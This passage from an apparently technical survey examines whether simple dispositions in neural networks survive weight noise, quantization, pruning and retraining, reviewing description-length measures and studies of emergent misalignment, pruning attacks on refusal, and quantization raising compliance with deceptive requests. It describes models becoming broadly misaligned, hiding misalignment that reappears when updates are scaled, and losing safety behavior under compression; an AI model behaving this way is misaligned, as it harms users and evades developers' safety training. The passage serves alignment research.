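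The result would still be relative to random initialization. To describe only what fine-tuning added, one could replace the distribution of initial weights with a bell-shaped distribution centered on the base model. The description length would then depend on the width of that distribution. Specifying the fine-tuned weights takes many bits if the distribution is too narrow, because they lie far out in its tail, or too wide, because the region around them holds a tiny share of the total probability.

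## Which of these measures already contain robustness?

If a disposition counts as simple because a large volume of nearby weights gives nearly the same outputs, then "simple dispositions survive weight noise" is true by definition. Several other measures have a similar problem with some kind of perturbation.

### Complex but robust, simple but fragile

Suppose a disposition is a lookup table that records whether the model yields or holds firm in each of 1,000 numbered situations. If each entry was decided by a coin flip, then almost certainly no description of the table is much shorter than 1,000 bits. If damage flips each stored bit independently with a probability of 1%, a single copy of the table will have about 10 wrong entries. If the network instead stores three copies and follows the majority, an entry goes wrong only when at least two of its copies flip. The probability of this is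 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so the expected number of wrong entries falls to 0.3. The table is no more complex than before, and the instruction to store every entry three times and take the majority adds only a short, fixed amount to its description.

The rule "always yield" has a very short description. If a network implements it with a single weight, deleting that weight removes the rule. Another network could implement the same rule in a thousand places, and a third could store the random table, which has a long description, only once. A disposition can therefore be simple or complex, and robust or fragile, in any combination.

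Robustness depends on how a particular network stores a behavior, but the shortest description of the behavior does not. Training might still tend to store simple behaviors more redundantly, and the claim about compact intent depends on something like this being true.

### Why noise-tolerant weights take fewer bits

Description length overlaps with robustness when researchers describe a behavior by describing the weights that produce it. Hinton and van Camp observe in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) that a network takes fewer bits to describe if some of its weights can be imprecise. They replace each exact weight with a bell-shaped distribution Q, whose width shows how much noise the weight can tolerate.

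Alice uses random bits to draw a precise value from Q, then sends it with a code based on another distribution, P, which she and Bob agreed on beforehand. She also sends the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers for the training data. Bob can now run the same learning algorithm, recover Q and work out which random bits Alice used. Those bits have reached him too, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the cost. What remains is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q. If the two distributions have the same center and widths σ_P and σ_Q, this comes to

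log₂(σ_P ÷ σ_Q) − 0.72 × (1 − σ_Q² ÷ σ_P²) bits.

With σ_P = 1, a weight that tolerates noise of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, one that tolerates 0.1 takes 2.6, and one that tolerates 1 takes none. The variational code that Voita and Titov used for probing has the same form, but the noise is in the probe's weights, not the language model's.

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) makes a similar argument without assuming bell-shaped weights. In a flat minimum, the weights lie in a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. One can describe a weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and recording which half contains it, until the remaining interval fits within the weight's tolerance. If weights range from −1 to 1, a tolerance of ±1/8 takes at most 4 halvings and a tolerance of ±1/64 takes at most 7. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call the first of their two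 conditions for flatness a "robustness condition".

One of their experiments also suggests that tolerance of noise and tolerance of deletion can differ. They trained small networks on noisy examples to decide whether a point lies to the right or left of a line. Ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the best possible classifier's, and a search for flat minima reduced the gap to between 0.00 and 0.25 points. The flat networks effectively used only one of their 20 hidden units, with a weight of about 30 or −30 from the relevant input. A little noise in a weight that large hardly affects the output, but deleting the unit would presumably reduce the network to chance accuracy.

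Noise tolerance can also guarantee that a shorter description exists. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added noise to the input of each layer of an image classifier. The noise was 10% as large as the normal input, and its effect shrank rapidly in later layers. They showed how to use this stability to compress the layers.

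The paper's simplest example is a classifier that takes the dot product of an input vector x and a weight vector c and uses the sign of the result. Both vectors have Euclidean length 1, and every training example lies on the correct side by a margin of at least γ. If each weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the result also receives noise of variance σ², so a classifier with a wide margin tolerates noise. To compress it, one keeps each weight cᵢ with probability 8cᵢ²/γ², changes the kept weights to γ²/(8cᵢ), and sets the rest to zero, which leaves each weight's expected value unchanged. Because the squared weights sum to 1, about 8/γ² weights remain. For a margin of 0.2, that is about 200 weights, whether the classifier started with ten thousand or ten million. With reasonable probability, the result for a given input then changes by no more than the margin, so the prediction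 stays the same.

Suppose the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and there are m training examples. Its error on new data then exceeds the original network's training error, counted with a margin, by at most √(q log r ÷ m), up to a constant factor. This guarantee covers only the compressed network, but *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended it to the original. Arora and colleagues also allow the description to use any string fixed before anyone looks at the training data. They suggest the network's initial weights, so that only the difference from them needs compressing. A base model could be used in the same way, so simplicity and noise tolerance still overlap when a researcher describes only the fine-tuning update.

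These results don't mean that every robust behavior is simple, because redundancy adds weights even though noise tolerance reduces the bits needed for each one. In the lookup table with three copies, each stored bit can flip with a probability of 1%. A code that allows for these flips needs 0.92 bits per stored bit instead of 1, so the 3,000 stored bits take about 2,760 bits, which is still far more than the 1,000 bits of the table itself.

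### Quantizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues measured how closely one of these quantities tracks actual damage. They used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 in the pretraining of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced levels, whose range they chose to keep the loss low. They then found the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A model that needs fewer levels is more robust to quantization.

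They compared this critical number with the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC). For each model, the relationship was close to linear over a range of checkpoints, with an R² of about 0.98, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Other perturbations gave less regular results.

| Perturbation | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range chosen to minimize loss | Critical number of levels rises almost linearly with the LLC over a range of checkpoints |
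| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | Also rises, but a line fits less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones | Models with higher LLCs are mostly less compressible, but the trend flattens late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise proportional to each weight | Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerate less noise |
| Random noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
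| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

The noise results come from an appendix, which suggests that changes in weight size during training complicate the results for noise of the same size.

The straight line is somewhat surprising given the theory. According to Urdshals and colleagues' derivation, the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, should grow in proportion to the LLC:

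bits per weight ≈ (λ ÷ d) × log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the LLC, d the number of weights and ε the tolerated increase in loss. They fitted the line to the number of levels itself. The size of the effect doesn't match either. With a tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so an LLC of 300 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would predict about 0.00000004 bits per weight, while even two levels take one bit. The theory may explain why both quantities rise together, but it doesn't explain these values.

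The critical number of levels and the LLC also both tend to rise as pretraining continues. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number against the training step gives curves much like those against the LLC. Other quantities that grow during training might therefore correlate with the critical number about as well as the LLC does.

The experiment is a reasonably good check on the LLC estimates, but citing it as evidence that simple models survive quantization would be a mistake. The LLC estimator and quantization both move the weights away from their trained values, and both results depend on how much the loss rises, so the experiment shows agreement between two tests of damage. Both tests also measured the loss on general text, which is weak evidence about a disposition such as sycophancy.

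### One function, stored in more and more weights

A small example shows how the LLC can differ from its estimates. Suppose a network has k weights, all equal to 1, and outputs their mean. The loss is the squared difference between the output and 1. The function and the shortest program that computes it are the same for every k.

The LLC also stays the same. The loss is the squared distance between the mean and 1, so λ = 1/2 however many weights there are. But noise of variance σ² in each weight partly cancels out in the mean, so it adds only σ²/k to the loss on average. Deleting one weight lowers the mean by 1/k and adds 1/k² to the loss.

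| Number of weights, k | LLC | Estimated LLC | Bits at a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ | Loss from noise with σ = 0.1 | Loss from deleting one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.083 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.0098 | 1.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0.0010 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The column of bits is calculated directly from the volume. If each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the column gives minus the logarithm of the share of weight settings whose loss is below 2⁻⁸. With more weights, a random setting is more likely to have a mean close to 1, so the description gets shorter as the network gets more robust. The difference comes entirely from the constant that the exponent leaves out.

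The estimates come from Ji and colleagues' formula for a perfect sampler, with the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia. For this network, the formula reduces to 1/(2 + 10k). The estimates are far below the true value of 1/2, and they fall at almost the same rate as the damage from noise does. At these settings, the estimator mostly measures robustness to noise, although the quantity it is meant to estimate doesn't depend on robustness.

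The extra weights protect against independent errors, which averaging reduces, but not against identical ones. If quantization rounds 1 to 0.9, it rounds every weight to 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 for every k.

### When error correction lowers the learning coefficient

In other networks, robustness does change the exponent. An argument from singular learning theory shows this with a machine that sometimes misreads its program. The program contains the symbol 0, which the machine reads as 1 with a small probability e. This probability acts like a weight whose best value is zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of the two possible outputs.

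If one misreading makes the output wrong, the loss is 2e², so λ = 1/2. If the machine reads the symbol three times and uses the majority reading, the output is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The loss is then about 18e⁴, and λ falls to 1/4. More generally, a symbol that the program can misread s times without making the output wrong adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ.

Two programs can therefore have the same length and give the same answers while the one with error correction has a lower local learning coefficient (LLC). The more robust program is then simpler by the LLC, though not by program length, and with enough data Bayesian learning will favor it for that reason. Nobody knows whether ordinary neural network training also favors more robust programs. Some transformers have backup heads, attention heads that take over when another head stops working, which may be a sign that it does.

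The machine's reading errors are independent, so the majority of three readings is usually right. But if someone permanently changed the symbol to 1, all three readings would be wrong. Robustness to reading errors is therefore different from robustness to pruning or lasting noise in the weights.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised a well-known objection to treating flatness as simplicity. It applies to networks built from rectifiers, units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 doesn't change the output for any input.

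The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same function. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight. The average squared error is about 0.0002 for the first setting and 0.01 for the second, fifty times as large.

Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the curvature around nearly any minimum arbitrarily large without changing what the network computes. Volume can't rank minima either, because the region of nearly equal loss around each one extends without end along the curve of rescaled networks and so has infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the step between Hinton and van Camp's argument and flatness. Unlike flatness, the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays the same when one changes the coordinates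 of the weights.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) responds to the rescaling objection by correcting the measure for scale. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) accepts that rescaling can manipulate simple definitions of sharpness, but defends flatness as a kind of wide margin. At a sharp minimum, the boundaries between classes pass close to training examples, so a small change in the weights can cause those examples to be misclassified. The objection doesn't apply to the LLC, because rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and such changes leave the LLC the same.

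Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite volumes by counting each setting of the weights in proportion to its probability at initialization. They needed this even without rescaling, because one set of digit images had pixels that were never used, and the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the outputs.

The debate has mostly been about whether flat networks do better on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that, on synthetic tasks, models can be sharp or flat and still generalize perfectly. But the network with weights of 10 and 0.1 is more fragile under noise of a fixed size, so the rescaled pair is another example of one function with two levels of robustness. A measure that gives both networks the same value ignores this difference, which makes it a better measure of simplicity.

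If the noise is proportional to each weight, the two networks have the same average error, about 0.0002 for noise of 1%. A researcher therefore has to say which kind of noise a disposition should survive. This might also partly explain why Urdshals and colleagues found a clearer pattern for proportional noise.

### The cost of teaching and the cost of removing

Excess description length (EDL), the number of trained parameters and the smallest sufficient rank all come from training a model until it shows the disposition. Testing robustness to further training means training the model again until the disposition disappears. Because the measures and the robustness test both rely on training, their results can correlate for that reason alone.

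For example, suppose an experimenter takes the network that averages k weights, starts with all the weights at 0, and trains it to output 1, then trains it to output 0 again, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. At each step, the distance to the target shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.2/k. Halving the distance in either direction takes about 3 steps with one weight and 34 with ten. Across values of k, the networks that learn the behavior faster also lose it faster, which is the opposite of what the claim about compact intent predicts. The function's simplicity can't explain this pattern, because all these networks learn the same function.

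The Adam optimizer's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so with Adam the number of weights would make little difference to either speed, and the correlation would largely disappear. A correlation between EDL and resistance to retraining could therefore reflect a real link between the two, or it could come from the optimizer, the learning rate or a base model that adapts quickly to any new data.

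Distillation and EDL both involve training a model to produce certain replies. They overlap even more when the student is the base model and the teacher's replies are the training data, because EDL then measures how much information the student needs to pick up the teacher's disposition. A student that needs little information will usually seem to preserve the disposition well.

### Each measure against each perturbation

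A measure can be related to a perturbation in three ways. The two are tied by definition if computing the measure involves applying the perturbation, or a close equivalent, and recording the damage. They share an instrument if the measure and the robustness test use a similar procedure, such as training or moving the weights, whose settings could make the results correlate. Otherwise, they are independent by construction, and a correlation would be a finding about networks.

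Some measures need more than one row because their relation to robustness depends on how the researcher gets the number. A program, for example, can contain a prompt, training examples or a compressed update to the weights. If the researcher shortens the update until the score drops, the program's length reflects how much quantization or pruning the update tolerates. The same is true of a parameter count found by deleting parts of a finished update, so the table assumes the count comes from training in a random subspace instead.

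Effective rank comes from discarding the weaker pieces of an update, which is a kind of compression. Rank is also related to noise in a layer's input. Arora and colleagues prove that a matrix's sensitivity to such noise is at least its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 1.1. A low stable rank allows low sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it, because the signal must also line up with the matrix's strongest direction. The result doesn't relate rank to noise in the weights.

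In the table, changed inputs are assumed to lie outside the class of situations that defines the disposition. If a researcher includes paraphrases and other languages in that class, a model has to respond consistently to them to reach the threshold, so every measure in the table that uses the threshold includes robustness to these changes.

| Measure | Weight noise | Pruning and quantization | Further training | Changed inputs | Distillation |
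|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, with a prompt | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Program length, with training examples | Independent | Independent | Shared instrument | Independent | Shared instrument |
| Program length, with a compressed update | Shared instrument | Tied | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Online code length of a probe | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
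| Excess or surplus description length | Independent | Independent | Shared instrument | Independent | Shared instrument |
| Number of trained parameters, in a random subspace | Independent | Independent | Shared instrument | Independent | Shared instrument |
| Smallest sufficient rank | Independent | Independent | Shared instrument | Independent | Shared instrument |
| Effective rank of a finished update | Independent | Shared instrument | Independent | Independent | Independent |
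| Estimated LLC | Tied | Shared instrument | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Volume at a fixed tolerance | Tied | Shared instrument | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Code length of noisy or low-precision weights | Tied | Tied for quantization, shared instrument for pruning | Independent | Independent | Independent |

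## What has been found when simplicity and robustness were measured on the same behavior?

Few researchers have measured both the simplicity and the robustness of the same behavior, even for the pairs that the table marks as independent. The closest study is about emergent misalignment. Most other evidence comes from experiments that measured robustness in detail but simplicity only loosely or not at all.

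### Narrow and general misalignment

A model trained only on bad medical advice usually starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, even though it could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why by comparing models trained to learn only the narrow behavior with models that learned the general one.

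After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned replies to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviors. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The general misalignment disappeared only at a dilution of 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

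The researchers had more success when they added a training penalty for KL divergence from the original chat model on conversations about other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned replies to the general test questions. A weaker penalty sometimes only hid the general misalignment, which reappeared when the researchers scaled up the finished fine-tuning update.

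They trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of update, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. Each steering vector has 5,120 numbers, and the two adapters in each pair have the same rank, so neither parameter count nor rank can show which behavior is simpler.

They measure simplicity as efficiency, meaning how low a loss an update reaches for its size (its norm). They scaled each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training examples at each norm. The general version typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow version did, and that loss was lower than the narrow version's lowest.

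Their measure of robustness is stability under noise. They replaced each update x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets its strength. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow version. Both results held for all three kinds of update. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

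The disposition that was simpler by this measure was therefore also more robust. In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues said that their metrics lack strong theoretical grounding and that they had not tested whether the metrics predict how models generalize.

### Efficiency and stability share the norm

The two measures are not independent. If y is as long as x, as the formula suggests, the noise grows in proportion to the update's length. For example, if the narrow update is 1.5 times as long as the general one, it receives 1.5 times as much noise at any ε. If the loss curves equally steeply around both updates, that noise raises the loss about 1.5² = 2.25 times as much for the narrow update, even though noise of a fixed size would raise both losses equally.

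The formula also shrinks the original update, to 0.8 of its length at ε = 0.6. The curve used to measure efficiency already includes the loss of the update at that length, so the noise test partly repeats the efficiency test.

Efficiency and stability correspond to two parts of a single description length. In Hinton and van Camp's code for noisy weights, Alice and Bob could center their agreed distribution P on the base model. An update of norm d would then add 0.72 × d² ÷ σ_P² bits, where σ_P is the width of P, and the remaining bits would depend on how much noise each weight tolerates. The general version would probably have the shorter code, partly because it tolerates noise. That result therefore couldn't also count as evidence that dispositions with short codes survive noise.

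Both tests also use the loss on the medical examples. The general version was trained to minimize only that loss, and the narrow version to minimize it plus a penalty, so one would expect the narrow version to have a higher loss. The reversion test depends less on the norm, but the models reverted while still training on bad medical advice. The test therefore shows which behavior the models move toward under this training, but not whether either behavior would persist under training on other data.

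### What a condition adds

The narrow behavior seems to need a condition, "if the question is medical". One of the researchers suggested, in reply to a reader's question about an early write-up, that this could explain the narrow model's higher loss, because an imperfect condition sometimes fails on a medical question and cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes. In an invented example, the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where the condition fails. Its average loss is 0.48 bits, although it does better on most questions.

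One reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical text and could assume that a doubtful question is medical. A simpler policy might instead have an advantage because training reaches a good version of it sooner. Another reader reported that models learn personality changes with less data than arbitrary conditions, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a password. To learn such a condition, a model has to connect its output to something in the input, which a uniform change doesn't require.

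The test data also favor the unconditional behavior. Every example of bad advice is medical, so the condition can raise the loss on these examples but never lower it. The noise test therefore shows whether bad medical advice survives, but not whether good behavior on other subjects does. Noise could destroy the condition and make the model misbehave everywhere without raising the measured loss. Testing the whole narrow disposition would require both medical and non-medical questions.

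### How general is the general behavior?

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets learned nearly the same direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this holds widely. They gave models 822 prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. Replies to more distant prompts tended to be less misaligned, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

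Writing the same harmful content as code instead of advice also reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average. In the Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were almost unrelated. The "general" behavior may therefore be a collection of broad tendencies that depend on the training data, and its description may need to include where each one applies.

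Other results support the idea that training tends strongly toward broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

However, further training can still change a behavior that is stable under noise. Rao and colleagues first found that a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, then traced much of this effect to differences in reply length. After they equalized the lengths, further training could still misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

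### Shortcuts and the amount of data

The amount of training data can change which behavior a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests this with image classifiers, measuring simplicity with a modified prequential code length and robustness by changing the inputs. Neither measure is defined in terms of the other.

The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The images also contain two unreliable clues. The digit's color is easy to use but only loosely related to the answer. A watermark, drawn from a bank of patterns, can be more informative, but the network has to memorize the patterns to use it.

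According to the theory behind the experiment, a network learns the rule with the shortest two-part code, so which rule it learns depends on the amount of data. For example, if the shape rule is 1,800 bits longer than the color rule but saves 0.3 bits per label (invented figures), it gives the shorter code once there are more than 1,800 ÷ 0.3 = 6,000 images.

Real networks followed this pattern. They relied on color when they had little data and on shape when they had more. Where the alternative was the watermark, they relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark at larger amounts. The predicted and observed dataset sizes for these changes correlated at 0.976, although real networks changed gradually rather than abruptly.

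The color rule was simpler than the shape rule but less reliable, while the shape rule was both simpler and more reliable than the watermark rule. The experimenters built in these differences in reliability by having only shape keep its relation to the answer. The correlation of 0.976 is therefore evidence that code length predicts which rule a network learns, but it doesn't show whether code length predicts which rule stays reliable.

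Another complication is that a disposition can persist even when a change of inputs makes the network less accurate. A network that relies on color gets the answer wrong when the colors change, but it may still rely on color. Likewise, if the users in a training set are nearly always right, "agree with the user" is a short rule that predicts good replies well. A model that learned this rule would give worse answers to users who are wrong, but it would be just as disposed to agree with them.

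### Safety training that depends on few weights

Research on safety training usually measures compactness by the share of a network's weights on which a behavior depends. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and others, which found that under 3% of the weights accounted for a model's safety behavior. They also cite 2026 work by Ponkshe and colleagues that found no cleanly separable subspace for safety training. A behavior can therefore look compact when researchers count weights but not when they look for a separate subspace.

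Researchers usually find the important weights by removing weights and recording the damage, so their measure of compactness depends on pruning. A behavior that relies on a few weights is by definition vulnerable to losing those weights, but not necessarily to random damage. If random pruning deletes 1% of all weights, it also deletes about 1% of the weights behind the safety behavior, whether those make up 3% of the network or 30%.

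Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, provide a better test because they changed how widely the behavior was stored. They trained four models to refuse harmful requests while relying less on a small set of neurons. These models withstood pruning-based attacks much better. They also resisted many attacks that only change the input, which the training method had not targeted. The success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%.

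This is good evidence that concentrated storage makes a disposition fragile. It is only weak evidence about description length, because the models still had roughly the same task of refusing harmful requests, and only the storage changed. The result resembles the lookup table stored in three copies, which became more robust without becoming simpler.

Emergent misalignment shows that a disposition can withstand one kind of damage but not another. General misalignment was more robust to random noise than narrow misalignment, but Orgad and colleagues found that it depends on a small set of weights. Removing these weights before the harmful fine-tuning reduced general misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. Removing weights identified with one harmful dataset often also reduced the general misalignment caused by another.

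Their main experiments concern the capability to produce harmful responses. This capability also depended on a tiny share of the weights, and it became easier to separate from useful abilities as safety training progressed. Harmful responses fell sharply when those weights were removed but largely returned after further training. A measure of robustness based only on pruning would have underestimated how much of the capability remained.

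### A compression argument for resistance to retraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, try to derive the fragility of safety training from compression. (The lead author is not the Ji who measured curvature in Pythia.) They treat a language model as a compressor of three datasets: a large one, D₁, from pretraining; a small one, D₂, from alignment; and an even smaller one, D₃, from later fine-tuning. Their theorem describes how well the model compresses the first two as D₃ grows:

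dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂| and l = |D₃| ÷ |D₂|.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data gets worse about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity, comparing the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

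The proof represents each dataset as a tree of binary tokens, cut off at a depth that increases with the size of the model. It also assumes that probability is distributed over the tree in a Pareto pattern, with a few branches holding much of the total. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. (There is also a problem with the definition as printed. It gives higher values for better compression, while their argument treats lower values as better.)

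The Pareto assumption matters because a simpler mixture gives a different result. Suppose the three datasets have no responses in common, even in their opening tokens, and the model gives each dataset a probability equal to its share of the data. If D₃ adds 1% to the total, the probability of every old response falls by a factor of 1.01. Encoding an old response then takes about 0.014 more bits, whether it came from the large dataset or the small one.

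A more basic objection is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. If the datasets were mixed, alignment data that made up one part in 10,000 would hardly affect the model's behavior. In practice, recent training can affect behavior far out of proportion to its share of the data.

#### Experiments on resistance and rebound

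In the first of two sets of experiments accompanying the theorem, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning. They trained earlier checkpoints on the replies of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the replies of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. In one comparison, for Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

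They interpret this as resistance to alignment. But the two directions use different replies as training data, and the earlier checkpoints' replies might just be easier to predict. If so, a lower loss would not show that the model returns more easily to its old behavior.

The other experiments test for rebound, in which models given more alignment training return to their old behavior faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the initial examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up below those of the other models.

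A faster fall alone would mean little, because a model that starts at a higher rate has further to fall. If each round of training closes half the gap to a rate of 20%, a model that starts at 90% loses 35 points in the first round and one that starts at 60% loses 20. But under that rule the first model would always have the higher rate, so the fact that the curves cross needs another explanation.

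Performance also fell faster at first, then more slowly, in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Ji and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the elasticity account to explain why later fine-tuning can undo alignment.

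The perturbation in this work is further training. The theorem relates its effect to the amount of data and how well the model compresses that data, which are different from the description length of a disposition. It implies that a simple rule and an elaborate one would be equally fragile if developers used equally large datasets to teach them. If a compact disposition takes only a few examples to teach, the theorem suggests that it would be easy to lose, which is the opposite of what the claim about compact intent predicts.

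### What goes first when developers compress a model?

The claim about compact intent also predicts that compression will damage capabilities before dispositions. Several recent studies measured both, but not the description length of either. They mostly tested refusal, bias or deception, not sycophancy.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while measures of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Those measures, such as similarity to a reference text, do not test difficult skills. Formats that kept about five or more bits per weight changed refusal by less than three points.

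Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, stored the weights of Qwen3-4B at four bits. The model's compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points, while its ability to follow explicit instructions hardly changed. Success on ordinary chat requests also fell, from 66.00% to 57.67%, so it is too simple to say that quantization damages dispositions first. Each rate comes from 300 prompts. If the samples were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about four points, so the rise in deception is fairly convincing, but changes of three or four points are weak evidence.

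*QuantiBias* (2026) reports a very different result for refusal in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and also found that capabilities broke first.

| Study | Compression | Disposition | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, Llama 3.2 1B | 4 bits per weight (GPTQ method) | Refusal fell by 68 points | Text similarity score rose by 8 points |
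| Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4 bits per weight | Compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.67% to 53.67% | Instruction following fell from 83.33% to 82.33% |
| *QuantiBias*, Qwen3.6-27B | Down to 1.13 bits per weight | Refusal stayed at 98% | Knowledge score fell from 95.2% to 87.7% |
| Dhoka and colleagues, four small models | 12.5% to 25% of blocks removed | Refusal score kept 29% to 64% of its value above chance | Mathematics kept 0% to 7% |

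The last two rows fit the claim about compact intent, but the first two don't. Results also varied by disposition within *QuantiBias*. As precision fell from four to two bits per weight, bias in open-ended replies rose, while refusal and capability stayed flat. Multiple-choice tests of bias did not detect this increase.

The tests also differ in how much a model has to get right. In Dhoka and colleagues' study, a mathematics answer counts as correct only if the final number is right, while a reply counts as a refusal if any of 27 phrases appears near its start. If pruning leaves a 70% chance of completing each step correctly, a problem with eight steps has a 6% chance of success (0.7⁸), while a refusal that takes one step has a 70% chance. Mathematics could therefore appear to fail first even if pruning damaged every step equally.

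A behavior can weaken even when the internal direction associated with it stays nearly the same. In every quantized model where Kadadekar measured the refusal direction, its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97, yet some of those models had lost much of their tendency to refuse.

#### Small updates and coarse rounding

Quantization might especially disrupt dispositions that need only a small update. Suppose 16 levels cover weights from −0.1 to 0.1, so the levels are about 0.013 apart, and fine-tuning changes each weight by 0.001. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, only about 7.5% of them round to a different level than before fine-tuning. Each of those weights moves by a whole step, so the average change is preserved, but with a lot of noise.

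In Soligo and colleagues' test, smaller updates received less noise. In quantization, the size of the noise depends on the spacing of the levels, so an efficient disposition could do well in their test and badly under quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work that fits the rounding argument, in which quantization restored up to 83% of the information that models had been trained to forget.

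#### Pruning can strengthen a disposition

Pruning can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compared two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat at a pruning ratio of 0.3. Refusal accuracy was 0.575 with the ordinary method and 0.741 with one that protected the parts of the model important for safety. Which weights are removed can matter as much as how many, so whether a disposition survives 30% pruning depends partly on the pruning method.

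#### What students learn from teachers

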